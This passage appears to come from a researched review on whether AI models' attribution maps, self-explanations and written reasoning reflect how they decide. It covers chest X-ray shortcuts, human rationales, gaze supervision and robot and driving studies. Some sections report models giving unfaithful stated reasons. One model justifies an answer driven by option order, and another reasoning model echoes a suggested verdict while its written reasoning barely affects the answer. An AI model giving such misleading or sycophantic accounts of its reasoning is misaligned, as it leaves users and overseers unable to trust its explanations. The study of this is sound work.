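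Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the group with poor results automatically. They clustered the pneumothorax images by the classifier's internal features and compared the clusters with the most and the fewest errors. Drains were present in 17% of the images in the cluster with the most errors and 84% in the cluster with the fewest. A person still has to look at the images in a cluster to work out what they have in common. But the method uses differences in the model's behavior, so it can work even when the shortcut and the disease are in the same place.

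### How often attribution maps find the disease

Common heatmaps are much too imprecise for a radiologist to spot the problem by checking whether the highlighted area follows the drain or the edge of the lung.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven attribution methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group outlined them again as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference (IoU) was on average about a quarter worse than the human benchmark, and its brightest point landed inside the finding nearly 30% less often than the point a radiologist chose.

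The results varied a lot between findings. Grad-CAM fell furthest below the human benchmark on lung lesions, and it generally did poorly on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Its IoU was higher than the human benchmark on two findings, consolidation (filled areas of lung) and atelectasis (collapsed areas).

The result for support devices, a label that includes tubes and wires, is the most worrying for the drain problem. The networks detected these devices very well, scoring 0.969 where guessing would score 0.5, but Grad-CAM's brightest point was on a device only 35.7% of the time. Perhaps the networks partly recognized these patients from other signs, such as the way a very sick patient lies for an X-ray. The simpler explanation is that Grad-CAM is too coarse for long, thin objects. If so, a pneumothorax model could depend heavily on a drain and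 still produce a map that peaks beside it, on what looks like ordinary lung.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the attribution method caused a badly placed map. They also counted only images where the model had correctly detected the finding, so that wrong diagnoses wouldn't count against the maps.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Riju, Joy and Anwar (2025) say in *Eyes on the Image* that medical vision-language models still struggle to match radiologists' attention. They added radiologists' fixations to a chest X-ray classifier and report improvements in both accuracy and spatial alignment. However, their system also receives a transcript of what the radiologist said, and a spoken description of a collapsed lung, for example, more or less gives the system the answer. The improvements can be attributed to gaze only if the comparison model receives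 the same transcript.

A heatmap can highlight the region clinicians expect and also highlight an artifact. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from correct diagnoses by *PulmoX-Net*, a model that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories. They gave the maps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility, judged that 95 matched the expected region at least partly, and noted attention to visible artifacts in nine. Since 95 and 9 add up to more than 100, at least four maps must have had both, and those maps would pass a test that checked only for the expected region.

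The review covered only correct diagnoses, so it couldn't show whether the maps look just as plausible when the model is wrong. If they do, a plausible map doesn't help a doctor decide whether to believe a particular answer.

Overall accuracy is not a safe substitute for examining how a model works internally. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that general-purpose and medical vision-language models can score well on average and still fail badly on particular findings. The main result held on a pneumothorax dataset in which a radiologist had outlined every case, so bad labels are a less likely explanation.

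Breaking the results down by disease would not reveal that a model depends on chest drains, because patients with and without a drain have the same diagnosis. Someone has to go through the images and record which patients have a drain, as the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner did in 2019.

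## Human rationales compared with language models' reasons

It is easier to test which parts of an input a model relies on when the input is text than when it is a chest X-ray. Each word has its own position, so a researcher can delete one and leave the others untouched, whereas a single patch of an X-ray heatmap can cover both a drain and the edge of a lung. People can also mark the words they consider their reasons, so researchers don't need an eye tracker.

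### Marking words and scoring the match

Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked people to label short reviews as positive, negative or neutral, then mark every word they thought was evidence for their label. In many older datasets, annotators were given the correct label and asked to justify it, so their rationales are even less like a record of a decision.

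The wording of the instruction also affects which words people mark. For a set of common-sense questions, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues told people to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in their answer. If a review said "A dull story with wooden acting. I walked out halfway," someone asked to mark evidence of its sentiment would probably choose "dull" and "wooden". But removing either word would hardly change that person's confidence, so they might mark neither under Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues' instruction.

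An attribution method gives every word a number, so researchers keep only the top few words, usually about as many as people mark. They then calculate an F1 score from precision and recall, as Ryu and Wallraven did for accident predictions. Precision is the share of the model's words that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the person's words that the model also marked. If the person marks "dull" and "wooden" and the model's top words are "dull" and "story", precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

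F1 can look respectable by luck. Suppose a person and a model each mark three words out of ten and have one in common. Their F1 is 0.33. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

They agree on six of the ten words (one that both marked and five that neither marked), so the observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.6. If each marked three words at random, the expected agreement *p<sub>e</sub>* would be 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore only about 0.05.

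Across 16 language models, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.29 between the words people marked and attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that AttnLRP builds on. People marked roughly 30% of the words, so random marking would have scored about the same.

### Deleting the words that both marked

Now suppose that a model labels the review as negative, and that its top two words are "dull" and "wooden", exactly the ones the person marked. The F1 is 1. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give formulas for testing whether the model needs these words, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

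sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(marked words only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the marked words))

Higher scores are better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In an invented example, the model is 0.98 confident that the full review is negative. Given only "dull" and "wooden", it is 0.97 confident, so sufficiency is 0.99. With those two words deleted, the review reads "A story with acting. I walked out halfway." The model is still 0.96 confident, so comprehensiveness is only 0.02 even though the overlap is perfect.

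The model may be following an OR rule, in which either the adjectives or the walking out is enough. The person may be following the same rule, but her marks can't show whether she is.

Another possibility is that the model calls nearly everything negative. Carton and colleagues check for this by giving the model an empty text. If its confidence in the negative label falls from 0.98 to 0.50, the whole review added 0.48 to its confidence, and the marked words account for about 4% of that. If its confidence falls only to 0.95, the review added 0.03, and the marked words account for two-thirds of that.

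This also happens with real text. In one Wikipedia comment that Carton and colleagues reproduce, an annotator marked one personal attack and missed another. Deleting the marked words lowered the model's confidence by 0.001.

### Two early tests of human explanations

Carton and colleagues ran these tests on six datasets, for tasks including judging movie reviews and checking facts, and found that human rationales do not necessarily score well. RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, was the most accurate of the four model types they tested. On five of the six datasets, the human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models. An attribution map that matched the human rationales perfectly would have received the same mediocre scores.

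The marked words were still useful. On three datasets, a model trained and tested on only the marked words was more accurate than one given the full text. But the marks can reveal the answer. If an annotator marks only the praise in a mixed review because she thinks it is positive overall, the model no longer has to weigh the praise against the criticism.

Human rationales can omit reasons that depend on something being absent. When a comment contained no personal attack, annotators marked nothing, because their evidence was that they had found none. Radiologists' finding-level gaze maps have the same gap when they leave out diseases that the radiologist ruled out.

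Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, used explanations that people had written about a model's mistakes. Annotators wrote sentences to trick a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. When they succeeded, they explained why the correct answer was right and why they thought the model had got it wrong. Three of the researchers then marked the words that each explanation treated as important.

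The researchers correlated these marks with the words' Integrated Gradients scores, then subtracted the correlation with an explanation of another example. BERT-base had the highest result of the eight models, at 0.39. ELECTRA-large was more accurate than BERT-base, but its result was only 0.20. Larger versions of the same transformer consistently matched people less well than smaller ones.

Prasad and colleagues also ran the models on a test designed to catch shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows from another that contains all its words. Models that matched human explanations more closely did not do significantly better on this test. The study could have missed a real link, because it included only eight models and used Integrated Gradients to measure which words they relied on. It also covers only examples that the models got wrong. The models are all long outdated, so their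 exact scores now matter less than the lack of a clear link between matching human explanations and avoiding a shortcut.

### Asking the model which words mattered

Current language models can themselves mark the words that support their answers. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, compared these self-explanations with human rationales and with LRP. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral on movie reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and on finding signs of forced labor in English news articles. When a model answered correctly, they asked it for the words that showed evidence for its answer.

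The self-explanations scored much higher on plausibility than LRP did. For English reviews, kappa between people and self-explanations was 0.53 to 0.60 for three of the models and 0.32 to 0.35 for Mixtral. Llama 3.1 did about as well in Danish and Italian as in English, while the other models mostly did worse. On the news articles, kappa ranged from 0.06 for one model on "abuse of vulnerability" to 0.44 for another on "physical and sexual violence", which has more obvious keywords. Kappa between people and LRP was close to zero in almost all cases.

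To measure faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the marked words and recorded how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. By this measure, the three kinds of explanation were about equally faithful. If plausibility were a guide to faithfulness, LRP should have done far worse than the others. But the test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish them, because the words LRP ranked highest were often in the instructions rather than the review, and masking words in the review leaves those in place.

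Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for this kind of task. That seems right for a user who wants to see the relevant words. But the human rationales were just as faithful, and they came from people who knew nothing about these models. Words like "dull" make a review negative, so masking them should make the review harder for any competent reader to classify.

The models agreed closely with people because their prompt was nearly the same as the annotators' instruction, so both were doing the same marking task. A model can be good at picking out evidence for the label "negative" even if it didn't use that evidence to choose the label. The researchers also had to tell the models how many words to mark in the reviews, because without a limit the models marked about 80% of the words.

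Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that training pushes models towards plausible explanations. Models learn from human writing and then from human ratings, and raters can judge whether an explanation sounds right but not whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

### Where people look when they read

Recording gaze avoids the problem of self-report, but readers look at words for many reasons. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used recordings of 12 people who read some sentences normally and others to do a task. The tasks were judging the sentiment of movie reviews and identifying relations in Wikipedia sentences, such as who worked for whom.

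The researchers compared viewing times with attention in transformers such as BERT. Averaged weights from the last layer matched viewing times poorly, which fits the doubts about raw attention weights. Attention flow, a method that treats the weights between layers as pipes of different widths and calculates how much can flow through from each word, did much better. The researchers also tested the E-Z Reader, a hand-built model of eye movements in reading, and a simple list of how rare each word is in English.

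For 48 sentences, they had recordings of both normal reading and the relation task:

| Compared with gaze | Normal reading | Relation task |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BERT trained on the task, attention flow | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Word rarity | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| BERT, average of last layer | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Word rarity serves as a baseline here, much as the center map does for photographs. It doesn't depend on the sentence or the task, yet it achieves most of BERT's score. On the movie reviews, word rarity and the E-Z Reader matched human gaze better than any of the transformers did.

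Training BERT to decide what a sentence says about a relation didn't bring its attention any closer to the gaze of people doing the same task. Both before and after this training, its attention matched people's gaze during normal reading better than their gaze during the task. The overlap therefore seems to come mostly from general reading habits, such as lingering on unusual words, rather than from how people make the decision.

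Brandl and colleagues then gave BERT the words of each sentence a few at a time, starting with the most important according to each map. BERT's confidence in the right answer rose fastest with maps from small networks trained only on the task, and those maps matched human gaze less well than BERT's attention flow did.

### Whose rationale counts as the human one

"The human rationale" usually means one annotator's marks or an average. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues collected rationales from 744 people in six groups: younger and older people who identified as Black, Latino or white. To make the comparison fair, they used only items where all six groups had chosen the same label, but the groups' rationales still differed.

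One question was where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the answer was a bus depot. One person might choose it because of "people standing", another because of "a line outside", and a third because of the whole phrase. Because people can choose the same answer for different reasons, a model's reason can match only some of theirs.

The researchers found that the annotators the models matched best were generally older, white or both. On the sentiment tasks, older people's rationales mostly scored higher than those of younger people in the same ethnic group. Scores differed little between groups on the common-sense questions. These results deserve some caution because the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054 in F1, and the average score was near chance. Each group also had only one annotator per item, and all 16 models were compared with the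 same annotations, so a few unusual annotators would have affected every model's score.

Even if these particular gaps are noise, a model could still be equally accurate for everyone while its overlap score depends on who marked the rationales. Larger models in the study tended to be more accurate but to match people's rationales less well, as Prasad and colleagues had also found.

Averaging people's rationales doesn't solve this, because the result can be a rationale that nobody gave. Suppose three people each mark two of the words "dull", "wooden" and "halfway", and each leaves out a different one. Two of the three people marked each word, so a majority vote marks all three words. If each person thinks her two words are enough, the vote also wrongly suggests that people need all three.

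Brandl and Eberle used averages like this for one of their sets of English reviews, keeping the words that at least half of the annotators had marked. On F1, three of the four models agreed with people more than the demographic groups had agreed with each other. An average is easier to match than one person's marks, which is also why a map of shared gaze can score above the human ceiling. The models' higher agreement therefore doesn't mean they are more human than people are.

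### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often with conversational phrases like "wait" and "let me check". This text looks much more like human reasoning than a list of marked words does.

A model's stated reason can also be misleading in the way people's reasons are. Agarwal and colleagues describe a model that had to say whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence about soccer. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common. When the options were swapped, it chose B again and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take them. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the options, just as the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right didn't mention position when explaining their choice.

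Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how the sentences in a model's reasoning text depend on each other. They took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on easy math problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They counted the later sentence as dependent on the missing one if its meaning changed. Eighty people then answered 50 questions in which they had to identify the one sentence, out of four, that a later sentence depended on.

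Participants were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and none of them reached 50%. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3. The Qwen3 figure is below chance, which suggests that something drew people to the wrong sentences. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

One printed example suggests what went wrong. The problem is about a man who runs 60-meter sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although an obvious candidate is the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 meters. Removing the restatement makes no difference, presumably because the model still has the distance from the problem itself. The movie review stayed negative without its adjectives because of the same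 redundancy.

So the people may have been right about which information the model needed but wrong about which sentence affected its wording. The experiment is good evidence that readers can't reconstruct a model's text sentence by sentence. Levy and colleagues tested the effect on the next sentence rather than on the solution, so the experiment is weaker evidence that readers misunderstand why the model reached its answer.

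### Newer tests of written reasoning

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the answer. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original text. The importance of a step is the change that it makes:

importance = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before the step)

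In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences that sound almost the same, each saying there might be a mistake. The one about the setup of the problem had no effect, but the one about the coordinates of one point raised the probability from about 0.52 to 0.94, an importance of 0.42.

Steps that clearly changed the probability by more than 0.1 were rare, at about 2% of steps in the main test. The researchers asked other language models to identify these steps from the text, and scored them on a scale where guessing gets about 0.02. When the final answer was wrong, models trained for this task scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. When the answer was right, they scored at most 0.10, though the maximum was above 0.5. Models without this training did even worse. All the models asked were fairly small, so stronger models or human experts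 might do better.

Du and colleagues also gave a small model stories whose authors had behaved badly, according to most readers. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses had at least one important reasoning step. When the prompt suggested that the author had done nothing wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses had such a step. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but its answer was mostly determined before the reasoning began.

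*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) reports a more favorable result. Models had to follow a chain of two to six made-up facts and write down the name at each link. The researchers then replaced the model's internal activity at one written name with activity from a run in which that link led to a different name. If the model was using what it had written, its final answer should change to one the researchers could predict.

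For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for replacements at a random place. Even changing the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so the written steps accounted for nearly all of the possible effect. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate was 54.8% overall, falling from 68% on the shortest chains to 30% on the longest.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ran the more common test, which edits the written name and lets the model continue. Qwen3-4B scored 88.2%, so this test seems to overstate how much the model relies on its own steps, especially on easy problems. Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the test and the model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation by Young of 12 open-weight models, in which faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and the type of training predicted them better than model size did.

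One study finds that about 2% of steps are important and another that 77% carry the answer, and both can be true. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and have an importance of zero if the model would almost certainly have written it anyway. For example, a model that reliably follows a chain of facts uses every fact, though none of them changes its chances of success.

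Of these studies, the lookup experiment comes closest to showing that a model and people follow the same steps. Qwen3-4B found each name and used it to find the next, as most people would on paper. But the prompt told it to write down every link in order, and there are few other ways to solve the puzzle. There are many more ways to judge a movie review, and a model can label one "negative" for some other reason and then write a sensible paragraph about the movie's dull story.

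## Training models to attend where people attend

Researchers can also train a model to match human attention, as the CoGaze team did with radiologists' gaze. This gaze supervision usually produces high overlap with human attention because that is one of its aims. It is less clear whether the training also changes how the model reaches its answers.

### Adding gaze to the loss

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. Gaze supervision adds a second term to the loss:

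total loss = task loss + λ × distance(model's map, human map)

The weight λ sets how much the match counts. At λ = 0, this is ordinary training.

Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, trained five vision-language models this way on video from head-worn cameras, with recordings of where the wearers looked. After seeing five seconds of video, a model had to describe what the wearer would do in the next two. The task loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the words of a reference description, which GPT-4V had written. The distance is a KL divergence between the model's attention *a<sub>i</sub>* to each patch and the human gaze *h<sub>i</sub>*:

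distance = Σ a<sub>i</sub> ln(a<sub>i</sub> / h<sub>i</sub>)

When the model's map comes first, the penalty is large for attending to something people ignored and small for ignoring something they looked at. If people divide their gaze equally between a cup and a kettle, and a model attends only to the cup, the distance is ln 2, or about 0.69. The distance would be infinite if the human map came first.

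On test videos, 68% of the model's ten most-attended patches fell where people looked, up from 42%. The descriptions also improved. For OpenFlamingo, one of the five models, similarity to the reference rose from 0.653 to 0.751. Adding the same kind of attention layers without gaze raised it only to 0.670, so little of the gain came from the larger network.

Another control, which is harder to interpret, used a single gaze point per frame instead of combining gaze over 200 milliseconds. OpenFlamingo then scored 0.651, no better than the original. Real human gaze therefore isn't enough, and the form of the map matters. None of these controls used equally broad maps from the wrong frames, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on where people looked. Pani and Yang also measured what the models got right, but not which features the models used.

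### The same features behind a more human map

The distance term can fall to zero while the features that drive the answer stay the same. Suppose a pneumothorax model divides its attention between a patch with the chest drain and a patch with the lung edge. For each patch, it multiplies its attention by the strength of the signal it detects there, then adds the two results to get its probability of pneumothorax. The radiologist's gaze map gives the drain 0.2 and the lung edge 0.8.

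| Model | Attention (drain, edge) | Signal (drain, edge) | Probability | Task loss | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before gaze supervision | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| After, still using the drain | 0.2, 0.8 | 4, 0 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0 |
| After, using the lung edge | 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0 |

The model in the second row attends to the drain a quarter as much, but the signal it gets from there is four times as strong. In Pruthi and colleagues' models, low attention weights hid a dependence on gendered words in the same way. The model in the third row has learned what the researchers wanted. The second-row and third-row models have exactly the same total loss, so the loss doesn't favor either one as long as the training images contain both cues.

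*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) came close to testing this on a real network, ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from Google that classifies photographs. The human maps came from SALICON, a dataset that approximates gaze with mouse movements. The loss had two terms. One penalized distance from the human map, and the other penalized any change to the summary vector that the network uses to produce its answer. Neither term rewarded correct answers. Training could change only the attention layers, which contain about a third of the network's parameters. A perfect result would therefore be a network whose attention matched the human maps and whose summary vectors were the same as before.

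The tuned network matched people better than the original on all five overlap measures, and its accuracy stayed the same. It also matched people better than a control network trained on maps from the wrong photographs. So the tuned network had learned something about where people look in particular pictures, beyond a general preference for the center.

Knights argues that the network also underwent "genuine representational change". The main evidence is a preference for small objects, measured as attention per unit of area on small objects minus that on large ones. The difference was +0.030 for people, −0.007 for the original network and +0.009 for the tuned one. Knights considers the change of sign difficult to explain as copying, but a network that learns to copy the human maps will move from −0.007 towards +0.030 and cross zero on the way. The tuned network moved a little over 40% of that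 distance.

The same procedure failed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that a transformer can change where it attends separately from what it represents, while a convolutional network has no separate attention weights to adjust. If that is right, it explains how the transformer kept its accuracy, but it also gives reason to doubt that the transformer's new attention map reflects a new way of deciding.

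### Irrelevant regions that worked as well

Even when gaze supervision improves a model's answers, the human attention maps may not be the reason. The best-known demonstration involves models that answer questions about pictures, which can often do well without using the picture. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's color. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this shortcut by making each answer's frequency differ between the training and test data.

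Two methods, HINT and SCR, raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 percentage points. Both train a model to make its correct answers more sensitive to the regions people consider relevant. HINT uses human attention maps like those that Das and colleagues collected, and SCR uses people's written explanations. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important. In others they used random scores.

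| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant to people | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Without either method, the model scored 40.1%. The differences between the rows are not statistically significant. The HINT model trained on relevant regions and the one trained on irrelevant regions were both right or both wrong on 89.7% of the questions, so they seem to have improved in much the same way.

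Shrestha and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularization, which means keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. The extra term interferes with learning, so the model relies less on which answers were common in training. That helps on VQA-CP, where those answers are misleading. If this is right, accuracy on the training data should fall, and it did, from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. Accuracy should also fall on an ordinary test set, where the common answers stay common, and it fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with the human-relevant regions.

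They then built a regularizer that uses no regions at all. It adds a penalty for giving any answer a probability above zero, including the correct one. For a correct answer with probability *p*, the two penalties add up to

−ln(p) − ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at *p* = 0.5. The model can still rank the correct answer first, but it no longer gains by being certain. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% on VQA-CP, about the same as the human maps.

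One important limit to this result is that HINT and SCR didn't make the models rely much on the relevant regions. Even after training on human-relevant regions, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. The experiment shows that human maps didn't cause these gains, but a method that changed the models' focus more thoroughly might have benefited from the maps.

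### Control maps for robots and cars

More recent experiments with control maps have had different results. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) applies gaze supervision to models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, so another network predicted where a person would look. The share of this predicted gaze that fell on the model's ten most-attended patches rose from 19% to 51%.

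In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 20 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator and trained a network to predict it. They used the predicted gaze maps to guide a driving agent, a program that learned by trial and error when to accelerate and brake. In some tests, parked or passing vehicles hid a pedestrian or an oncoming car.

The table gives success rates for one set of robot tasks and for the driving tests with hidden hazards, averaged over their four types of scene.

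| Maps used in training | Robot | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 56.3% |
| Predicted human gaze | 95.5% | 75.3% |
| Uniform | 57.1% | – |
| DeepGaze, a saliency model | 86.3% | – |
| Random masks | – | 50.8% |
| Class activation maps, made without human data | – | 71.5% |

If any interference with learning were enough, the uniform maps and random masks should have helped too. They didn't, so regularization doesn't seem to explain these gains. That makes sense, because a model can improve on VQA-CP by relying less on answer patterns it learned in training, while a robot has to find the right bowl. However, concentrated maps from other scenes would be a fairer control than the uniform map, which pushes the model to attend equally to everything.

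The other two controls suggest that a map's usefulness doesn't depend much on whether it comes from human gaze. DeepGaze learned from human gaze on still photographs, and its maps barely helped the robot. The class activation maps involved no human data, yet they helped the driving agent almost as much as predicted gaze did, and the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. The useful maps probably all highlight the object that matters for the task.

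The robot maps could also reveal which object the arm was about to reach for, because the network that predicted gaze could use later frames of the demonstration. A box around that object might have worked equally well. Most of the gain came from two of the ten starting positions. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the bowl was next to the plate, and from 70% to 100% when it was on a cabinet.

Average success across four sets of robot tasks rose from 82.0% without gaze supervision to 90.8% with a very small λ, but fell to 41.6% with a large one. Pani and Yang conclude that gaze supervision works best when it is weak. They didn't establish that the robot's movements depended on the map they had adjusted, which came from one layer of the model. The part of the model that plans the movements can also use the image patches directly.

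The driving study provides better evidence that guidance changed what the agent learned. In a left-turn test, agents with and without guidance both succeeded 71% of the time in the town where they trained. In a new town, the guided agents succeeded 65% of the time and the others 33%. The unguided agents had presumably learned cues specific to the first town. Zhuang and colleagues think one of these was the sidewalk, because the unguided agent's attention map highlighted it while the guided agent's map highlighted the oncoming car. This is plausible, but testing it would require changing the sidewalk or removing the car and rerunning the agent.

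### Rewarding attention inside a box

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, put overlap into a reward instead of a loss. Their model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, writes its reasoning before answering a question about a picture. It produces eight responses to each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has a part for the correct answer, a part for the right format, and a part for overlap:

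overlap reward = (map values inside the box) / (map values over the whole image)

The box encloses the region needed to answer the question, so it is closer to a rationale than to gaze. The map estimates how much each part of the image contributed, through the written reasoning, to the answer.

A model with all three rewards had 30.1% of its map inside the box, compared with 25.3% for a model without the overlap reward. It also scored 1.5% higher on average across nine benchmarks. A model trained with the overlap reward alone scored only 0.6% below the full method. This suggests that learning to find the relevant region was a large part of the improvement, although a model rewarded for attending to the wrong boxes would be a useful comparison.

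Gong and colleagues added noise to the images to test whether the model relied on the boxed regions. Noise inside the boxes reduced the trained model's accuracy more than the original model's, which is evidence that it had come to depend more on those regions. Their figures don't support their other claim, that noise outside the boxes hurt the trained model less. Its accuracy fell by at least as much as the original's, and it remained more accurate in some of these tests because it started out more accurate (74.4% against 70.8% on clean images).

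The noise test is more informative than the overlap score, but it supports only the claim that the model uses the same region as people, not that it uses the same features within that region. Gong and colleagues had checked their maps with deletion and insertion tests, but on a smaller, original version of Qwen2.5-VL. A map that is faithful before training can become less faithful when training rewards changes to it.

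### When human guidance improves recognition

The most encouraging evidence for human guidance comes from object recognition. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), Fel and colleagues found that more accurate existing networks tended to be less similar to people. They then developed a training method, the neural harmonizer, that improved both accuracy and similarity.

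The human data came from ClickMe, a collection of maps showing which parts of a picture people selected as important for recognizing the object. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later account of the method, reports that people chose less of the background than networks did and focused on parts of the object. These were parts of the face for animals and functional parts for other things, such as the spade of a shovel. The harmonizer adds a term to the loss that compares the network's map with the human map at several scales, so both the general region and the finer details count.

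Fel and colleagues measured similarity as a rank correlation relative to the human ceiling. They also reported how well an average of the ClickMe maps matched individual maps, a baseline like the center map in the Princeton study.

The harmonizer's result shows that a model can have human-like maps without losing accuracy. It is also some evidence that the maps contain useful information about objects, since an animal's face is a better guide to what it is than the grass behind it. But the higher accuracy could also come from regularization. A control like the one Shrestha and colleagues used would help test this, by training the same network on reversed or mismatched ClickMe maps. If accuracy rose just as much, the human content of the maps would not be the reason for the gain.

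Better performance under new conditions is more informative than accuracy on familiar images, because many shortcuts fail when conditions change. The robot model is the clearest example apart from the driving agents. When the researchers varied the lighting, its success rate fell from 95.5% to 89.1%, while the model without gaze supervision fell from 85.9% to 77.2%. Knights's classifier, however, did no better on distorted photographs or on a separate test set with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, even though its overlap with human attention had improved.

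Robustness still doesn't show that a model has adopted the human process, since different processes can be robust. The class activation maps, for example, made driving agents more successful in a new town without any human data. If training made models fail on the same items as people, that would be more specific evidence, but the recent gaze and box experiments measured only success, accuracy and overlap.

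Another kind of training changes the data instead of the map. Knights cites work by Geirhos and colleagues, who trained networks on pictures with altered textures, so that texture no longer identified the object. The networks came to rely more on shape, as people do, and were more accurate on distorted images. For pneumothorax, the equivalent would be a training set where drains are equally common in patients with and without the disease. A model that kept using the drain would then get more answers wrong, so the task loss itself would favor using the lung edge.

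### When a match stops being evidence

Gaze supervision makes high overlap likely whether or not the model shares the human process. In the earlier invented example, high overlap had a probability of 0.9 with a shared process and 0.6 without one. Suppose training on gaze raises these to 0.95 and 0.93. A researcher who starts with a 0.2 probability of a shared process and then finds high overlap should conclude that the probability is

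(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.93) ≈ 0.20

She has learned almost nothing from the overlap. She may have good reason to start with a probability above 0.2, if she thinks gaze supervision tends to teach models the right features. But she needs other evidence for that confidence, such as the model's performance in new conditions or tests that change the image.

A model can learn to attend where people look, even on new images, and still base its answers on something else. Gaze-VLM's 68% overlap was on test videos, so the model had learned to match human attention and hadn't just memorized the training maps.

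A match with human attention is better evidence if the model wasn't trained to produce it. Gong and colleagues' model without the overlap reward had 25.3% of its attention map inside the boxes, up from 23.7% before reinforcement learning. The increase is small, but the model was rewarded only for correct answers and format, so it is better evidence of a link between accuracy and attention than the larger increase in the model rewarded for overlap. Zhuang and colleagues supervised the driving agent's attention only for the first 500 training steps. Nothing in the later training rewarded the match, but the agent's map stayed closer to human gaze than the unguided agent's did.

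Researchers can also test a gaze-supervised model with a different type of map from the one they trained to match gaze. If they trained the attention weights, they could use a masking method such as RISE. For the model that gets a stronger signal from the drain, the attention weights would peak at the lung edge, where the radiologist looks, but the RISE map would peak at the drain, because hiding the drain changes the answer.

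## Direct tests of whether the decision processes match

A second kind of attribution map can reveal that a model still depends on the chest drain, but it also shows only locations. Other tests compare which cases a person and a model get wrong, compare how their answers change when a researcher alters the input, or examine what happens inside the model as it produces an answer. These tests can distinguish between decision processes that would produce the same map.

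### Shared errors

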